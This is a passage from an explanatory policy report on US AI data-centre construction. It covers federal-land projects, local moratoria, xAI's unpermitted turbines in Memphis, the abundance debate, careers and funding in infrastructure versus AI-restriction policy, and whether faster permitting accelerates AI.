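The larger project is at the Portsmouth site in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is the developer, and OpenAI has agreed to rent most of the campus for 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter, put the full plan at about 10 GW and OpenAI's share at 8 GW, in phases from 2028 to 2032. Portsmouth is the only federal site that would meet IFP's 5 GW threshold. The project also extends beyond federal property. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, found plans for data centres, gas generation and power lines on the surrounding land, as well as new applications to Ohio's environmental regulator.

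At Paducah, Kentucky, Brookfield plans a 1.8 GW campus and NextEra plans 2 GW of gas generation plus batteries. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), construction should finish in 2031, and the state's utility regulator still has to approve the power contract. The conditions attached to the government's help concern electricity prices. The project is meant to supply more generation and storage than the campus needs, to help hold down other customers' bills. The announcement includes no commitment to protect AI models.

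Progress elsewhere is slower. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the government chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a data centre with 2 GW of its own power (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Energy Department invited proposals and then turned them down, at least for now. An official there told Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department would concentrate on completing and signing the leases in Ohio and Kentucky. The department was still working to sign those leases in late August 2026, after OpenAI had announced its own deal, so a tenant's agreement with a developer doesn't prove that the developer has a federal lease.

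If all three surviving projects go ahead in full, they might supply about 14 GW. Ostrovsky projects 100 GW of American AI data centres by 2030, and much of the federal capacity would come later, so most of the growth will have to be on private land.

### Local refusals

A company that wants to build on farmland usually needs the city or county to rezone it. Officials hold a hearing and vote, and they can refuse. They can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt to new approvals. According to The New Republic, places with moratoria by early 2026 included Prince George's County in Maryland, St. Charles in Missouri and several counties in Indiana and around Atlanta. The two counties around Oak Ridge have since adopted two-year moratoria, though these don't bind the city, which has its own zoning.

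Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition, estimated that local resistance blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that a further $98 billion was blocked or delayed in the following three months. These totals rely on developers' announced plans, some of which would have failed anyway, and a delayed project may still go ahead. A blocked project may also move elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's council voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre known as Project Blue into the city, and the developer then pursued it in the surrounding county with a design that would use less water.

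Electricity bills are a major cause of the opposition. The independent monitor for the grid operator PJM attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough generation for 2025–26 to data centres, and PJM's customers share that cost. But new demand doesn't always raise prices. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states with growing demand had tended to see smaller price rises, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. New customers can lower prices when the grid has spare capacity and raise them when it doesn't, and the AI boom has used up much of that capacity.

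The poll results in The New Republic's article depend heavily on the question asked. A poll by Politico and Public First found 37% in favour of data centres and 28% against, with many people undecided. In a Heatmap poll, 44% supported building a data centre, fewer than supported a gas plant or a nuclear reactor. When Morning Consult asked about banning new data centres, opponents of a ban led by two points in October 2025, but supporters led by five in November.

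Elections that month gave politicians a clearer signal. A Virginia Democrat who campaigned against data centres unseated a Republican in a district that includes part of Loudoun County, the centre of the industry. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices. The November 2026 midterms, which Democrats also won, are harder to interpret because national results have many causes. Democratic senators still split over the permitting act later that month.

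### Building ahead of permits in Memphis

xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, in a disused appliance factory near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. It ran gas turbines on the site, a form of behind-the-meter power, before it had an air permit for them. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs. The company relied on an exemption for temporary machines, and the county health department accepted this. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, about six months after xAI had applied. The federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear in January 2026 that turbines of this kind need permits even if they are temporary.

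Much of the reason for the hurry was financial. The site opened with about 100,000 chips, and IFP's figures imply that each idle chip costs $940 a month, so a six-month wait would have cost more than $500 million.

More than a dozen local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and some city council members knew nothing of xAI's operations, according to The New Republic. The extent of the harm is disputed. Tests done for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but they did not measure ozone, which forms from turbine exhaust. The AI Now Institute says a later project met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same people's air.

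NEPA reform would have made no difference here, because the missing approval was a local air permit. A faster air permit might have removed the temptation to start the turbines without one, but a permit office that must decide quickly still has to be able to refuse. In Memphis, the county approved the turbines only after people had been breathing the exhaust for months.

### Can America already build?

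The New Republic uses the data-centre boom to argue against the whole abundance agenda. The agenda's premise is that the country can't build because too many people can say no, yet large companies are building data centres quickly. Communities that oppose these projects now depend on hearings, air-quality rules and public-interest lawsuits, which are among the obstacles that abundance writers criticise. In some places, data-centre developers are outbidding housing developers for land, so the boom may worsen the housing shortage, which is the shortage the movement cares about most. The AI Now Institute likewise regards the agenda as convenient for technology companies.

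Abundance writers can reply that very rich companies' ability to build data centres on private land doesn't show that a city can build flats or that a utility can run a power line across three states. The New Republic concedes that different restrictions apply to each, and reports that gas supplies more than three-quarters of the on-site power now being added at data centres. Reformers can cite this as evidence for their case, because companies burn gas on site partly because they can't get a grid connection soon enough.

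Another reply is that hearings and lawsuits favour people with the time and money to use them, who are often not the people with most at stake. Klein and Thompson argue this, as Bagley did before them. The criticism is fair when applied to a lawsuit that holds up a wind farm for years, but much weaker against a moratorium, because voters elect, and can remove, the county commissioners who vote for one.

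IFP's narrower defence is that an exclusion from NEPA leaves laws such as the Clean Water Act in force. Neighbours lose an environmental study and the chance to sue over it, but they keep the legal limits on pollution. This defence applies to the exclusions IFP proposed, but not to its suggestion that the Defense Production Act might override zoning and state environmental rules. Trump's order separately directs the Environmental Protection Agency to change its air and water regulations to speed up data centres.

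Some in the abundance movement would rather leave AI out of it. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the Abundance 2025 conference, said of AI, "We want nothing to do with that." But Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, lists AI as one of its five core policy areas.

The AI Now Institute wants Congress to protect local control, forbid private data centres on federal land and impose a national moratorium until public protections are in place. It argues for national action because a county that refuses a project can push it into the next county, and the two still share the air and the electricity bills. Supporters of new housing argue similarly that states should overrule local zoning, because each town would prefer the next one to take the flats. Both sides therefore accept that a local vote can harm people who had no part in it. The AI Now Institute would still let a county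 be stricter than federal law, whereas IFP's broadest proposal would let the federal government overrule the county.

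## Working on AI infrastructure policy compared with working on AI restrictions

People who work on AI infrastructure policy spend a lot of time finding out who has the power to end a particular delay. A data centre waiting for electricity may need a decision from its utility, the regional grid operator, a state commission or FERC, and a good proposal sent to the wrong one achieves nothing. They then draft the order or clause that would fix the problem, brief the staff who could adopt it, and later check that the agency did what it promised.

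### What the work is like

Employ America, an economics think tank that also works on energy, succeeded at this in 2022. American oil producers were slow to drill because they feared another fall in prices. Employ America's staff, including Arnab Datta, argued that the Energy Department could reassure them by agreeing in advance to buy oil for the national reserve at a fixed price. The department's own purchasing rule was the obstacle, and the department changed it that October without a new law from Congress.

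Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP) took a similar approach when he testified to the House science committee in April 2025 (Fist 2025). He asked the Energy Department to use an existing loan programme to convert retired coal sites, and repeated IFP's requests for new NEPA exclusions and for security rules on federal land. Each request named something the department could start on under its existing powers, which is much easier for an official to act on than a general complaint that permitting is too slow.

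Dean Ball drafted the AI Action Plan during his months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which controls no budget and has no formal power. In Statecraft's 2025 interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he says that agencies sent comments on his draft, some of them contradictory, and that he decided between them because he "held the pen". He found that job titles mattered little and that visiting agencies in person was very useful. He also received memos that he had to approve within two hours, without any background. An outsider who wants to influence a document at that stage needs to have usable wording ready.

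The work continues after a law passes. Agencies are now rewriting their procedures to fit the 2026 permitting act, so people in this field will comment on drafts for months. They will also lobby the congressional staff who decide how much funding agencies get to carry out the reforms.

### Employers, pay and ways in

Besides IFP and Employ America, employers include the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, and the Abundance Institute, which favours market-based energy reform. Congressional offices, the Energy Department, FERC and state utility commissions need people who understand the same subjects. Companies also have their own staff. Nvidia, for example, has a director of infrastructure policy.

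Few published vacancies are for permitting alone. Foundation for American Innovation's *Job Listing* (2025) lists energy and permitting as one of several specialisms for an AI policy fellow. Its *Senior Research Fellow, Cybersecurity & AI Policy* posting covers security standards for data centres, the part of IFP's bargain that the government dropped. The analyst in the Abundance Institute's *KAP 2026-2027* (2026) would look for regulatory bottlenecks, mostly in state law, and write testimony about them. For comparison, Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* collected vacancies from across AI policy in mid-2025, including some at groups that work on safety laws, among them his own employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

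| Post | When advertised | Yearly pay | Experience or work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAI, AI policy fellow | May 2025 | $75,000–125,000 | Experience in AI or AI policy |
| FAI, senior fellow in cybersecurity and AI | Undated, now closed | $150,000–250,000 | A background in technical cybersecurity |
| Abundance Institute, energy analyst | April 2026 | Not stated | Knowledge of state energy rules |
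| IAPS, compute policy researcher | 2025 | $81,000–220,000 | Chips, export controls or data-centre security, among other fields |
| Encode, policy analyst or director | 2025 | $110,000 or more | Drafting AI bills and building coalitions for them |
| Secure AI Project, operations head or chief of staff | 2025 | $115,000–160,000 or more | Running a group that helps states write AI safety laws |

The pay ranges overlap so much that pay gives little reason to prefer either kind of work. Seniority affects pay more, but a handful of job advertisements can't show what people usually earn.

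The Horizon Fellowship is a common route into policy work for people from technical fields. It trains them in policy and places them in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank for one or two years. Wildeford gives the pay as $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows, and says every fellow has found a placement. A fellow could ask for an office that handles energy, but the programme covers emerging technology in general. People who can't leave their jobs can try policy work on the AI safety side through the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which takes about five hours a week from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $5,000. Fellows write a memo and learn how to get its proposal adopted.

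*The US AI policy landscape*, a guide for people who want to reduce AI risk, advises beginners not to insist on an AI job. A congressional intern may spend much of the day answering phones, but meets people and learns how offices make decisions. Congressional staff jobs often require only a bachelor's degree. The advice not to insist on an AI job probably applies even more strongly to permitting, since someone who spends a year at a utility commission learns things about interconnection that few AI organisations could teach.

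Fist and Datta came to the field from different professions. Fist's staff profile at the Institute for Progress (IFP) lists jobs as a machine-learning engineer and as head of strategy at an AI hardware company. He was then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, before moving to IFP. Datta is a lawyer who has held posts at Employ America and IFP at the same time. *Compute in America* needed both backgrounds because it involved estimating how much power chips would use and finding laws that might speed up the supply of that power.

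### Who pays for the work

The largest announced source of money is the Abundance & Growth Fund, which Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched in March 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), the fund would spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, committed $60 million. Other private donors matched that, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, also contributed. The New Republic attributes $60 million to Collison, but the fund's announcement, which is the better source, gives no figure for him.

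Permitting gets only part of the fund's money, which also pays for work on housing and scientific research. The announcement lists permitting as something the fund "may" support. Coefficient Giving, a founding donor of IFP, committed to the fund for three years, partly because it expected political conditions to change. Organisations that depend on the fund therefore can't count on it beyond early 2028.

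Critics see a conflict of interest, because many of the people and companies behind the abundance movement would profit if data centres were cheaper and faster to build. The New Republic points out that John Arnold, whose philanthropy often funds abundance groups, joined Meta's board to advise on energy for its data centres. A trade association funded partly by Google, OpenAI and Nvidia sponsored the Abundance 2025 conference. Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman, lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle before launching a pro-growth group in early 2026.

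These links don't prove that donors dictate anyone's conclusions. One test is whether a group takes positions that cost the industry money. IFP's April 2025 paper by Fist on how to keep China from buying 1.3 million AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell is weak evidence of independence from American AI companies, because they compete with Chinese ones and can gain from such limits. IFP's demand for strict security at data centres is better evidence, because those companies would have to pay for it. Coefficient Giving is also among the largest funders of work on AI risk, so both kinds of policy work rely partly on the same donor.

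### Differences and overlap with restriction-focused work

| | Infrastructure policy | Restriction-focused AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Faster approvals, federal land and finance | Model rules, export controls or a pause |
| Usual allies | Energy and AI companies, some unions, politicians in both parties | AI safety researchers, and security officials on export controls |
| Usual opponents | Environmental groups and neighbours of planned sites | AI companies on many model rules, Nvidia on chip controls |
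| Specialist knowledge | Energy law, power grids and project finance | Model testing, chip supply chains and computer security |
| Signs of success | Months saved and gigawatts connected | Companies obey the limits, and feared harms do not happen |

People who work on AI infrastructure policy and people who work on AI restrictions both have trouble claiming credit for results. A new power line is easier to see than a disaster that never happened, but infrastructure advocates can't always show that their work made a difference. xAI found power in Memphis without their help, and no permit reform could have shortened the queue for turbines. Both groups end up counting laws and orders, which are easy to count but may change little.

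Fist works on both infrastructure and restrictions. In the testimony where he asked for faster permits, he also called export controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China matching American AI. He urged Congress not to abandon them after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, but thought they could not replace building better models in the United States. He doubted that testing models before release would be enough to contain dangerous abilities, because developers elsewhere would soon publish models with the same abilities. He wanted companies to use their models to find and repair weaknesses in critical software before that happened, and he wanted a large public programme to understand how AI models work internally. Someone who shares these views could work on permits and chip export controls in the same job.

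*The US AI policy landscape* notes that political appointees usually leave when a new administration takes office while civil servants stay, and that a think tank's party ties can help or hurt it. A change of administration can also end policies. The Trump administration kept Biden's offer of federal land but not the security conditions on companies.

The 2026 midterms may have the opposite effect. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call the data-centre backlash a crucial element in the Democrats' victories. According to Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, and the governor of Texas lost to a challenger who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium. Krueger, an AI researcher who wants a pause in AI development, quotes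 one Democratic representative who would make a pause the party's first priority in the new Congress. People working to get power lines approved can still find Democratic allies, as the vote on the permitting act showed, but those working to get data centres approved may find fewer.

Work on AI infrastructure policy also depends on investor confidence. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an October 2026 estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If investors pull back, fewer companies will need faster permits, whoever is in power.

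### Does faster building make AI more dangerous?

Supporters of infrastructure work expect AI companies to build large data centres somewhere, and prefer sites that American officials can inspect. Andy Masley, a writer on data centres who also worries about advanced AI, argued in a 2026 essay that a few giant campuses are easy to find, and that pressure to scatter computing among smaller buildings would make it harder to know where companies train their most advanced models. A domestic site makes oversight possible, but some authority still has to require it, and Trump's data-centre order doesn't do so.

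Supporters also see faster permits as something the government can trade for safety terms, as in IFP's proposed zones. The 2026 permitting act makes that trade harder because it speeds up approvals for every kind of project, including power for companies that protect their models badly, which leaves the government less to offer. If Bookbinder is right that later administrations can't tighten a permit, anyone who wants safety terms in one would have to get them included when it is first issued.

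People who want AI to slow down object to permitting reform on the ground that more power means more computing and therefore faster AI. Some of their opponents agree that more computing speeds up AI. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, argue against a moratorium because "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." If they are right, building data centres faster also speeds up AI, which gives advocates of a pause a reason to oppose permitting reform.

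How large the effect would be depends partly on how AI research uses computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this rough model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, labour includes work done by AI. Research needs both ideas and the compute to test them. Doubling research compute while labour stays the same makes progress 37% faster, and halving it makes progress 27% slower. A company could offset the halving with 76% more labour, but AI labour would also use compute. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli lowers this to under 50%, because a company has good reason to buy more compute for researchers who become more productive. He thinks this favours rules that restrict research compute.

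In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a paper useful to people working on AI infrastructure and to people working on AI restrictions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most recent gains in model capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during training, so about 32,000 of them could finish a 10^26-operation run in 90 days, drawing between 20 and 50 megawatts. Anthropic has forecast that a single run in 2028 will need 5 GW, at least a hundred times as much.

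A shortage of gigawatt sites would therefore not have prevented those training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better algorithms takes many experiments. The shortage would slow AI mainly by limiting experiments and the number of users a company can serve. His post also discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for slowing AI in a way that doesn't involve electricity. Companies would set limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in relying on this one.

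Local bans slow AI much less than a national shortage of data centres would. Masley argues that they barely slow the most advanced training, which happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. He knew of no local ban that had affected one of them. Companies usually build elsewhere when a site is refused. Masley cites an estimate by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere, so the real delay would probably be shorter. Masley doesn't give the calculation, and a ban in Virginia would surely matter more than one in Vermont.

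The estimate also weakens the argument that faster permits are dangerous. If closing a state to data centres for a year delays AI by a few hours, speeding up permits there can't make advanced AI arrive much sooner. National measures could matter more. Masley thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy, and says he could be badly wrong about the backlash if it leads to one.

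Leading companies could also keep their research going through a modest shortage by outbidding others for compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Masley therefore expects bans to make AI more expensive and scarcer for the public while the models keep improving. But Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for AI's output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company short of chips would then have to divide them between paying customers and experiments, and might cut some research.

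Regulators could also use the electricity supply to control AI. A large data centre needs a grid connection, and a regulator could refuse one until the company disclosed who would use the computers and agreed to shut them down in an emergency. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, already has a separate class for cryptocurrency miners and can charge customers who misstate what their computers are for. But a company with its own gas turbines can avoid the grid, and a utility's engineers have no expertise in judging AI models.

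Chips are easier to control than electricity because few companies can make them. Krueger thinks a moratorium on data centres would not be enough to stop AI, so he would halt production of the chips used for training. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, and governments would track down existing training chips. Krueger and his co-authors estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of those existing chips. This plan would be far harder to negotiate than a county moratorium, but it would not require blocking power lines.
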